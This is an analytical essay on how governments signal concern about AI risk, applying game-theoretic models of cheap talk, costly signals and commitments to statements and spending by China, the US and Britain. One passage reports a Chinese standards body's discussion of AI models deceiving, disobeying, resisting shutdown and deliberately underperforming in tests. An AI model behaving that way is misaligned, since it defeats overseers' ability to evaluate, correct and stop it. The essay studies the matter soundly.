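Diplomats deal with the same foreign governments for years, which gives them a reason to be honest. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori, 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk in a repeated game. A state caught bluffing communicates less effectively and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future, so it has a reason not to bluff even if its own voters would never punish it for bluffing. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) recounts one of Sartori's cases, from 1968. If President Johnson had made an empty threat over Czechoslovakia, the United States could have gained a reputation for bluffing, which would have made its stance over Berlin less credible.

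Sartori's mechanism works only if other states can discover a bluff. Suppose a false warning about AI gains a government 3 units now, but exposure would lose it 10 later. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected loss is 5 and the government does better to be honest, but if the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 1 and it does better to bluff. Other states may eventually learn whether a government tested its country's largest models before release, as it claimed, but they may never learn whether its president was worried. The mechanism therefore gives them much more reason to believe factual claims about policy than professions of concern.

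Another deterrent to bluffing does not depend on reputation. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes how Russia asked Germany in 1876 what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The reply was only words, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that such a threat can be informative because it can damage a whole relationship. The threatened state may arm, find new allies or strike first, and Germany would not have risked that if it had cared little about Austria.

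Trager uses a $100 example to distinguish costly signals from costless ones. A message is a costly signal if sending it costs the sender $100. It is a costless signal if sending it is free but the receiver believes it and takes $100 from the sender in response. Expecting that response deters the sender from bluffing.

How much a government's warning reveals depends partly on the reaction the government expects if listeners believe it. An unconcerned leading state has little reason to announce that its best models have begun to evade control, because inspections and alarm could follow. A lagging state that calls for vigilance can expect a more favourable reaction.

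A government can also stay quiet because it fears how others would react. In Trager's model, a resolved state sometimes hides its resolve so that its opponent won't prepare, which can lead to a war that a frank statement would have prevented.

### Several issues and several audiences

At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they were "not now talking about Laos". He wanted Khrushchev to believe that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* explains why admitting that one issue matters less can make a state more believable on another. In its example, there is a 60% chance that a state would fight over each of two issues. The state names a single issue only when it would fight for that one alone, so naming it raises the other side's belief that it would fight for that issue from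 60% to 100%. It claims to care about both when it would fight for both (a 36% chance) or for neither (16%), so that claim raises the belief that it would fight for both from 36% to 36/52, or about 69%.

By the same logic, a government reveals more about its concerns if it says it wants limits on AI-designed pathogens but admits it can live with faulty chatbots than if it calls every AI risk grave.

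Wolitzky describes a related model of a seller who wants a buyer to take either of two goods. The buyer has no reason to believe praise for both, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A government that always wants its rival to slow down might likewise be believable about which of two dangers is worse. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, because a seller with even a slight preference for selling one of the goods would call that one better whether or not it was.

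Wolitzky notes that reaching several listeners at once can make a public statement more credible if the speaker wants to push two of them in opposite directions. For example, a government might want to exaggerate AI danger to a foreign rival but understate it to investors at home, and exaggerating in public would also alarm the investors. But a government may be frank with a trusted ally in private when it could not be in public.

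A leader's instructions to officials are closest to the case where Sally has reason to be honest. If a president tells regulators that loss of control is a priority, they will spend time and money on it, which an unconcerned president would consider a waste.

### Four tests for a statement

- Would an unconcerned government say it too? If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however sincere the speaker sounds. The other tests help to answer this one.
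- Does it cut against the speaker's interest? This depends on how the speaker expects listeners to react if they believe it.
- Is it specific? A bluffer can invent precise details, so precision proves nothing by itself. But others can catch a government out on a specific claim, and a government that ranks dangers has to admit that some matter less.
- Does the government repeat it to officials at home? They may act on it, so a bluff would waste their effort.

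### Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech

Chinese president Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should ensure AI is "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and near the end of the speech he urged his listeners to keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

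Xi could easily have said this even if the Chinese government were unconcerned, since no government argues for uncontrolled AI. He did not specify whether he meant AI systems escaping their operators or people misusing them. He named no system, threshold or deadline, and did not rank the dangers.

The speech also served Chinese interests. Right after the line about human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) linked this complaint to the American-led restrictions that have kept advanced technology from China. Xi also celebrated a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. China could expect to gain goodwill and lose nothing if listeners believed he was worried about AI.

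On the other hand, a government using AI danger to stall a rival would presumably ask others to slow down, and Xi did not. But he encouraged open source and sharing, which fits poorly with a fear of losing control, because nobody can recall a powerful model once its developer has published it.

The long summary of the event by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the line about human control and the complaint about national security but omits the line about loss of control. Any summary omits things, so the omission is only faint evidence that the ministry did not consider that line important.

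To take plausible figures, if the Chinese government had a 90% chance of including such language if it were concerned and a 75% chance if it were not, the speech would raise the probability that it is concerned from 40% to 44%.

### A collection of Chinese statements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, put Xi's words first in a memo of Chinese statements. The memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, updated 13 October), gives the speaker and source for each. In 2023, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries.

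The memo is good evidence that these people made these statements, and it refutes the claim that Chinese officials never mention loss of control. It can't show how representative the statements are, because MIRI set out to compile ones that demonstrate a desire to coordinate on AI. A government that talks constantly will produce a dozen of those whether or not it is concerned. To learn more from the collection, an observer would need the results of an equally thorough search for dismissive statements.

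Several of the most alarming quotations come from scientists. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. His statement is strong evidence of his own views but weak evidence of what the leaders who decide policy believe. Some of the official quotations express no fear. Premier Li Qiang, for example, called for a global governance framework, which a government could want for the influence it would bring.

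MIRI's interpretation of Xi has also become more cautious. The July version of the memo introduced his words as a warning that AI "could escape human control", which is a stronger claim than the speech makes. The October version quotes him without characterizing his words.

Nearly all the official statements were for foreign or international audiences. The main exception, which MIRI added in October, is a September 2026 text by TC260, the body that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards. TC260 wrote that AI is trending towards improving itself, and that whether this might exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance". It listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models, and discussed industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming in tests.

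The TC260 document passes two tests that Xi's speech fails: it is specific, and the people most likely to read it are the Chinese companies and officials who use the standards. An unconcerned government would have less reason to tell its own engineers about models that resist shutdown than to tell the United Nations that humans should stay in charge. The document is weaker evidence than it would be if it were private, since foreigners can read it too, and a standards committee can be more worried than the Politburo. I would still give it more weight than all the conference speeches in the memo combined.

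### Donald Trump from "hoax" to guardrails

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. The next day, President Trump told journalists in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed the warnings about it on unnamed "negative forces", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). By 26 September he was comparing fears of AI with other "hoaxes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

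Six weeks later Trump sounded more accommodating. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

Trump's explanation in September was that the United States was ahead, and being ahead gives even a concerned president a motive to dismiss the danger. The word "hoax" is therefore weaker evidence of unconcern than it would be from a president whose country had no lead to protect. It is still some evidence, because a concerned president could have stayed as vague as Trump had been in Ireland. If 30% of concerned leading governments and 60% of unconcerned ones would talk this way, the probability of concern falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

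The president's November remark cut against the interest he had declared, so it deserves more weight than the same words from Beijing. But he named no guardrail and attached a condition that could exclude most of them. He had also mentioned guardrails earlier, in Ireland, so his position changed less than the contrast with "hoax" suggests. Lawmakers and technology executives had been calling for a slowdown, which gave even an unconcerned president a reason to sound flexible. If 70% of concerned governments and 50% of unconcerned ones would have made the remark, the probability that his government is concerned recovers only to about 0.32.

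This calculation assumes that his concern stayed the same. He may have changed his mind, and an observer can't tell from his words whether he did or only changed tactics. Ten days after the Reuters report, he was again warning against regulation (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

American diplomacy did not follow Trump's public line closely either. On 24 September, the day he was due to discuss AI with Xi in Washington, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted him as saying he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The same day, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. The summit then produced an agreement on a safety channel, according to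 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A president who wants to reassure American companies while exploring a deal with Beijing has reason to say different things in public and in private, so Trump's public remarks alone would have been a poor guide to his government's actions.

### Three accounts of the Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. By Trump's account, reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence, but didn't go into what the word meant. Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control and address its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

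A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the more definite claim that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

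Each account suited its speaker. Trump could answer his critics without naming a rule that American companies would have to follow, Xi repeated the main safety message of his Shanghai speech, and Bessent had an achievement to report from the trip. The accounts are compatible but share little beyond the idea that AI needs some limits.

Bessent's version is the most informative of the three, because he attributed a specific position to Xi that Beijing could deny. It is still weak evidence that either government fears losing control of AI. Generals usually want to keep authority over major operations, so a government without that fear could accept the principle while giving up almost nothing. Xi had also already agreed with President Biden in November 2024, as MIRI records, that AI should not control nuclear weapons, so it was unsurprising that he agreed to something similar two years later.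 A written order from either leader to his armed forces defining which operations count as major would be better evidence, because commanders would have to change their plans to follow it.

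## What does spending on AI safety reveal?

A government that wants foreigners to believe its warnings about AI can spend money on the problem. James Fearon called this sinking costs. Under his 1997 definition, which Quek quotes, the act must be "costly for the state to take in the first place" but must not change how the state later ranks fighting and giving way. For AI, this means the government pays upfront, can't get the money back, and afterwards has exactly as much reason to neglect AI safety as before.

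Few real acts meet both conditions, and Quek notes that Fearon himself saw few pure examples. Burning a pile of banknotes would qualify. Building a laboratory to test dangerous AI models would not fully qualify, because owning the laboratory makes testing cheaper and so makes the government more likely to test. Mobilizing troops, the usual textbook case, also falls short because it improves a state's chances of winning.

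Burning money costs both types of government the same, but it can still reveal which type a government is if being believed is worth more to one than to the other. Suppose a rival would slow its AI programme once convinced that the government is concerned. If a concerned government values that slowdown at 12, because it fears what the rival might build, and an unconcerned one values it at 6, only the concerned one would burn 8 to get it. But an unconcerned government that is behind in AI might also value the slowdown at 12, for the chance to catch up. Then both would burn the 8, and the rival would learn nothing about whether the government is concerned.

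### Price and burden

The amount spent on safety is a poor guide to what the spending reveals, though press coverage usually leads with it. These two measures, with invented numbers, show why.

| | National testing institute | Research on controlling AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 20 |
| Side benefits (cyber defence, jobs, prestige) | 95 | 2 |
| Value of added safety to a concerned government | 30 | 30 |
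| Value of added safety to an unconcerned government | 5 | 5 |
| Net result for a concerned government | +25 | +12 |
| Net result for an unconcerned government | 0 | −13 |

An unconcerned government breaks even on the institute, so it would build one for even the slightest diplomatic credit for seeming concerned. It would fund the research only if that credit were worth more than 13. If the credit is worth 8, only concerned governments will fund the research, although it costs a fifth as much as the institute.

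Both measures burden an unconcerned government by 25 more than a concerned one, because the two types differ by that much in how they value safety. Side benefits don't change this difference, but they make the measure attractive to both types. Wealth has a similar effect, since a sum that would force a poor government to close hospitals is negligible to the US government, whether or not it is concerned about AI risk.

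### Paying now or later

Quek classifies costly signals by whether the sender incurs the cost when it sends the signal or later, and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Fearon had described two of the four combinations, and Quek added the other two, installment costs and reducible costs. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

| | Cost falls whatever the sender does | Cost depends on what the sender does |
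|---|---|---|
| Paid now | **Sunk cost:** a government buys specialised testing equipment that it can't resell | **Reducible cost:** a government deposits a bond, and gets it back if it lets inspectors test its models |
| Paid later | **Installment cost:** a government signs an unbreakable ten-year contract for outside testing | **Tied hands:** a government promises to block untested models, and will lose votes if it doesn't |

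Most safety spending involves installment costs. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. He puts the cost of special storage for the weapons at $384 million in all and the upkeep of one base at about $260 million a year, so total upkeep exceeds the construction cost within two years. When the United States has only announced a base, it has not yet incurred any sunk costs.

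Some installments are unavoidable, for instance when dismantling a base would cost more than keeping it. Others are only expected, and the sender may stop paying them. Quek observes that expected installments may need a penalty for stopping before they are credible. Funding for AI safety institutes is nearly always of this kind, since a government can close an institute in its next budget. Announcing several years of funding is therefore closer to promising the money than to spending it.

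Revocable spending does have one advantage for an observer, because each renewal is a fresh decision. Suppose a concerned government would renew an institute's funding 95% of the time and an unconcerned one 75% of the time. One renewal is weak evidence, but five independent ones would raise the probability that a government is concerned from 0.4 to about 0.68. In practice renewals are not independent, because civil servants often renew a small programme without any minister thinking about it. A renewal by a new government, or in a year of cuts, deserves more weight.

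### CSET's AI examples

CSET applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), with case studies of military AI, American efforts to promote "democratic AI", and companies releasing language models. It usefully catalogues what governments could do, but several of its examples don't fit the categories they are placed in. The first problem is the definition of costly signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes them as pledges or actions for which policymakers will suffer a loss if they back down. That covers tied hands but not sunk costs, which are lost whether or not the sender backs down.

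CSET gives two examples of sunk costs. One is large investment in facilities for testing AI, which fits the term fairly well, except for any equipment the government could resell or use to build better models. The other is a requirement for developers to license or register their algorithms. This doesn't fit, because companies bear much of the cost, most of it comes later, and the government can repeal the rule.

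Licensing may also bring a government benefits unrelated to catastrophe. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes how China began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. The think tank campaigns against regulation, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a more sympathetic source, also reports that the evaluations required in 2023 focused primarily on politically sensitive content. A government that cared only about censorship would therefore have wanted much the same system.

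CSET classes tools to account for the AI chips in data centres and continuing verification of AI systems as installment costs. They fit that category only as long as the government can't easily stop paying for them. Accounting for chips would also help the United States enforce its export controls against China, so an American government unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk would still have a reason to pay for it.

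Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, is the example of reducible costs that fits least well. A developer may recover that money through better products whether or not it keeps any promise, whereas in Quek's scheme a signaller recovers the cost only by keeping its promise.

CSET classifies unilateral policy statements as tied-hands signals, but they bind a government only if somebody will punish it for abandoning them. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) introduced an article by its researcher Owen Daniels on President Biden's executive order on AI and the importance of clear signals. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Singer and colleagues recount, and nothing in the order imposed a penalty on him for doing so.

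### Three safety bodies compared

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety in November 2023, and China later created what it calls its counterpart to them.

| | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until a recent change of name | China AI Safety and Development Association |
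| Money | About $80 million a year, with a further £120 million promised | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | No separate budget apparent in June 2025 |
| Staff | Over 100 full-time | Small; no permanent director | No dedicated staff apparent in June 2025 |
| Legal powers | Presents itself as a research body, not a regulator | Depends on companies' voluntary cooperation | None apparent |
| Work on catastrophic risk | Tests powerful models before release | Tests models for dangerous abilities | Speaks for China abroad; some members test models |
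| Undisclosed | How long the new money must last | Results of recent tests | Funding and sponsoring ministry |

Britain spends eight times as much on AI safety as the United States, but the difference does not measure their relative concern. Britain has few frontier developers of its own, and its AI safety institute gives it early access to foreign models and a place in international discussions. The American government has other ways to get both.

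### Britain's institute

Singer and colleagues say that the British institute began with £50 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies that the British budget is now roughly $80 million. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The £120 million is about a hundredth of one per cent of the British government's annual spending, so a government could afford it whether or not it was concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

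The Treasury also said that the security package would give investors confidence and help to unlock growth, reasons that would appeal even to a government unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk. The package included £100 million for a laboratory applying AI to biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so an observer who treated the combined £300 million as Britain's sacrifice would count three times what the government committed.

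A government unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk would have less reason to fund the institute than to fund cyber defence. The institute tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept it going. An unconcerned successor could have closed it without much fuss, but the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, is expanding it. I think this record is stronger evidence of concern than the £120 million.

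The institute's own statements are less useful. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. An institute that existed only for prestige would probably sound more confident, but a body that wants more money has a motive to describe an unsolved problem. Downing Street released the letter on the day Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Because the government chose to publish it, the letter is a signal rather than an index.

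Spending on research also commits Britain to very little. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry, and it describes its work as research, testing and cooperation with developers, not licensing or enforcement. In September more than 70 members of Parliament asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A concerned government might also refuse, since a British ban would not stop American or Chinese developers. Given the refusal, though, the spending is evidence that Britain will pay tens of millions of pounds a year to understand the danger, but not that it would accept a large economic loss to reduce it.

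### The American center

The American body has changed its name twice. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. These changes are weak evidence of how concerned the government is, because renaming a body takes almost no effort. Even if dropping "safety" suggested falling concern, it would be unclear what adding "super intelligence" suggested. Singer and colleagues found that the center kept many of its core functions after the first change.

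The center's budget is better evidence of Congress's concern than of the president's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had unanimously backed a bill to put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an attempt to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. Legislators who wanted to look concerned could have voted for the larger figure at little risk to themselves, because an authorization only permits later spending. They may have held back out of ordinary caution about getting the bill passed.

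The administration's handling of the center is more informative. ABC News reported that the center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next director left in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent agency, took over as acting director. In November the center still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August.

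Filling the post would cost almost nothing, so lack of money is a poor explanation for why a concerned administration would leave it vacant. Suppose 25% of concerned administrations and 60% of unconcerned ones would leave such a post open for more than three months. The vacancy would then lower the probability that the administration is concerned from 0.4 to about 0.22.

Another explanation is that the work is moving elsewhere. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will influence or suppress the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring more prominence and money. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. The silence shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence alongside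 the vacancy, because a concerned president might want to keep dangerous findings secret and close at hand, while an unconcerned one might want to suppress inconvenient findings.

### China's association

The Chinese association was launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, discussed the launch in a newspaper article on 12 February. Some accounts date the association to June 2025, probably because Singer and colleagues published their detailed study of it that month.

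The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Fu said the government had supported its creation, but it was unclear which part of the government had done so, or what its relationship with the association was. Some members already test AI models, for instance to see whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The association itself showed few signs of taking on such testing within China.

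Much about it suggests a diplomatic front. It launched abroad, and in June 2025 its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

The case for growing concern rests on who is involved and what they focus on. Andrew Yao, one of the leading figures, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". The association's launch document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so China didn't need that language to join them. But the language did help with the British and American institutes,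 which focused on catastrophic risk.

These two readings are partly about different people. Yao and his colleagues had been warning about AI for some time before the association gave them a platform. The leaders who allowed it may have wanted to be included in talks on AI. To judge the leaders, an observer has to compare what they approved with their other options. The percentages here are invented, and the starting probability is again 0.4.

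| What China might have done by mid-2025 | If its leaders were concerned | If unconcerned | Probability of concern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created no national body | 30% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Created a network without its own money or staff | 30% | 40% | 0.33 |
| Created a funded body that tests Chinese models | 40% | 10% | 0.73 |

On these figures, creating the association is slightly better evidence of concern than doing nothing, but it still lowers the observer's estimate, because a concerned leadership would more often have gone further. The result depends on whether the member institutions were already doing adequate tests. If they were, a concerned leadership might have seen no need for new staff. Raising the 30% for a bare network to 45% for this reason would give a final probability of 0.43, just above the starting value. Either way, the association by itself is weak evidence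 about China's leaders, and the diplomatic reading explains its design better.

Communist Party documents are better evidence of growing Chinese concern than a launch event in Paris, because officials have to act on them. In July 2024 a plenum of the party's leadership set the goal of an AI safety supervision system, and listed it alongside public safety problems such as pandemics. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. These documents don't establish that the leaders fear losing control of AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

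Events in 2026 support both readings. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai organisation that Xi celebrated in his July speech, began with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Brazil. It was a far larger diplomatic effort than the association, and shows how much China values influence over AI governance, whatever it thinks of the danger. In September China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wanted a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks set up quickly. Such a system could be expensive and still be weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because a security ministry would gain powers from it and could use the same monitoring to police political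 speech.

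## Do laws and public promises reveal concern or only bind the state?

Spending money on AI safety leaves a government as free to neglect the subject as it was before. Laws and public promises are supposed to bind it by penalising it if it breaks its word. The penalty may well make the government behave safely, but that doesn't show outsiders that the government is concerned about AI.

### Fearon's game

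The standard model, from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), is about threats of war. Fearon compared tying hands with sinking costs in two versions of a game in which a challenger may try to take something from a defender, and only the defender knows whether it would fight.

The defender moves first and chooses how strong a signal to send. In the tied-hands version, the signal is a public threat, and its strength is the audience cost, the political damage the defender's leader would suffer for not carrying out the threat. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender either fights and bears the losses of war, or backs down, loses the disputed prize and incurs the audience cost. If there is no challenge, the defender loses nothing by having made the threat. In the sunk-cost version, the defender pays for the signal whatever happens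 next.

In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) gives payoffs for a closely related game in which the state that wants something makes the threat. That state gets 0 if it leaves things as they are. Its opponent here would rather give way than fight.

| Outcome for the threatening state | If resolved | If unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent gives way | 10 | 10 |
| War | −1 | −12 |
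| Backs down, no audience cost | −10 | −10 |
| Backs down, audience cost of 6 | −16 | −16 |

An unresolved state that meets resistance loses 12 by fighting and 10 by backing down, so it backs down. An audience cost of 6 raises the loss from backing down to 16, so the state fights instead. The opponent knows that resisting now means war with either type. It would lose at least 12 by resisting and 10 by giving way, so it gives way whatever it believes about the other state's resolve. Both types therefore make the threat and get what they want, and the opponent learns nothing about which type it faced.

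Suppose instead that escalating has a sunk cost of 5 for a resolved state and 11 for an unresolved one. Only the resolved state escalates, and it nets 5, while the unresolved state stays at 0. With tied hands, each would have got 10. This illustrates one of Fearon's two main results, that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because a threat that works requires no spending, whereas sunk money is lost even if the signal succeeds.

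Tying hands also raises the risk of war. In another of Slantchev's examples, one opponent in three would rather fight than give way, and the threatening state can't tell which kind it faces. Making the threat has an average payoff of 5 for a resolved state and about 1.7 for an unresolved one, so both make it. A third of the threats end in war, and some unresolved states fight wars they started only because they had expected the other side to yield.

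Fearon also found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal, meaning that they never create or pay a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. A leader who intends to fight doesn't expect to pay the audience cost, so she can raise it freely, and an opponent has reason to doubt a leader who raises it only partway. Fearon acknowledged that leaders sometimes bluff in real crises, and regarded this as a puzzle.

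Many real acts combine the two kinds of signal. Mobilizing an army, for example, is expensive but also makes fighting more attractive. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models both effects together, and bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium. A state may mobilize hoping its opponent will give way, then retreat if it does not. The paper also shows that keeping the peace may take more mobilization than going to war, so the size of a mobilization is a poor guide to whether war will follow.

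AI safety laws are usually mixed acts too. A government has to pay for a regulator and risks criticism if the regulator does nothing. But an unconcerned government could accept both for diplomatic credit, then back down the first time an important domestic company objects. Observers are therefore likely to learn more from the first difficult enforcement case than from the regulator's launch.

### From threats to promises of restraint

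A government that promises to restrain its AI development faces the opposite temptation from one making a threat. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that states bargaining over a disputed asset try to exaggerate the conflict between their goals, while states offering reassurance try to show that their goals are compatible. Patell and Guest therefore change Fearon's game so that the penalty falls on a state that exploits its power instead of on one that backs down from a fight.

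A promise holds if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose a government has promised to keep untested AI models off the market. It would gain 10 by secretly allowing one through and lose 25 if caught. It does better to comply only if the chance of detection is above 40%. At 30%, the expected penalty is 7.5, so it does better to cheat. Harsher penalties can make up for poor detection only to a limited extent. If the chance of being caught were 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 200.

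These figures describe an unconcerned government. A concerned one might gain only 2 from cheating, because it fears what the untested model could do. With an expected penalty of 12.5, both would comply, so nobody could tell from their records which government was worried about AI. A penalty large enough to make every type of government comply produces safe conduct without revealing which ones are concerned.

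The decision to accept the penalty may still be informative. Suppose that signing the promise earns a government a reward, such as a trade concession, which it keeps even if it later cheats.

| Expected penalty | Reward for signing | Concerned government | Unconcerned government | What reveals the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 8 | Signs and complies | Signs and cheats | Later conduct, if observers can see it |
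| 12.5 | 8 | Signs and complies | Refuses to sign | The signature |
| 12.5 | 12 | Signs and complies | Signs and complies | Nothing |

With the higher penalty and a reward of 8, an unconcerned government gets 10 by refusing to sign and doing as it likes, 8 by signing and complying, and 5.5 by signing and cheating. If the reward rises to 12, signing and complying becomes its best choice. A strict agreement with generous rewards is therefore very good for safety, but signing it doesn't help identify who is concerned, because unconcerned governments also sign and comply. A rival that only wants dangerous models kept off the market should be satisfied with such an agreement.

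Patell and Guest find a similar result when the reward is avoiding a war. In their model, a state is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, and its rival will attack first unless reassured. If the penalty for aggression is at least as large as the gain, both a restrained state and an aggressive one accept it, and neither attacks. The basic model has no equilibrium in which only the restrained state accepts the penalty, because an aggressive state would also accept it and wait. Accepting the penalty can distinguish the two only if the aggressive state would rather fight immediately than leave its advantage unused.

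### Commitment and signalling

Martin draws the same distinction for international institutions. Joining one can be a signal because of the entry costs described earlier, while membership is a commitment because breaking the institution's rules brings penalties.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating on an institution's rules is worth 10 to any state, while cooperating is worth 6 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one. A penalty of 8 reduces the value of cheating to 2, so both states cooperate. Martin calls this a strong commitment. A penalty of 5 reduces the value of cheating to 5, so only the reliable state cooperates, which makes the institution a weak commitment. With no penalty, even the reliable state cheats. By the same reasoning, a government that ignores a voluntary AI pledge might still be concerned enough to keep an enforceable one.

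Martin thinks most institutions are weak commitments. She cites a finding that members of military alliances break their commitments about 25% of the time when war comes. States may have a good reason to keep penalties for violations modest, because members facing severe penalties might leave an agreement if it became harder to keep than expected.

Martin's work with Page Fortna on peacekeeping shows how accepting outside monitors can be a signal even when the monitors have little power. Peacekeepers in civil wars are usually too few and too lightly armed to enforce a ceasefire. But a government that invites them gives up some sovereignty and lets foreign troops watch what it does, which it is more likely to tolerate if it values peace. Data on 64 cases from 1989 to 1997 largely fitted this explanation. A government that let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories would accept a similar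 burden, which would show that it valued the agreement, perhaps because it feared AI or because it wanted a rival to stop.

### A deposit returned on compliance

Most penalties for breaking a promise depend on someone being willing to impose them later. A reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit, avoids this problem. A government could place money with a neutral third party and get it back after five years if inspectors found no breach.

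If inspectors would catch half of all breaches, a government that cheated would expect to lose 12.5 from a deposit of 25, the same as from an ordinary penalty of 25. The deposit therefore binds the government and reveals its concern under the same conditions as the penalty. Its advantage is that the government has already handed over the money, so a later government could repeal the promise but would lose the deposit. Even an honest government loses the use of the money in the meantime, which at 4% simple interest a year comes to 5 over the five years.

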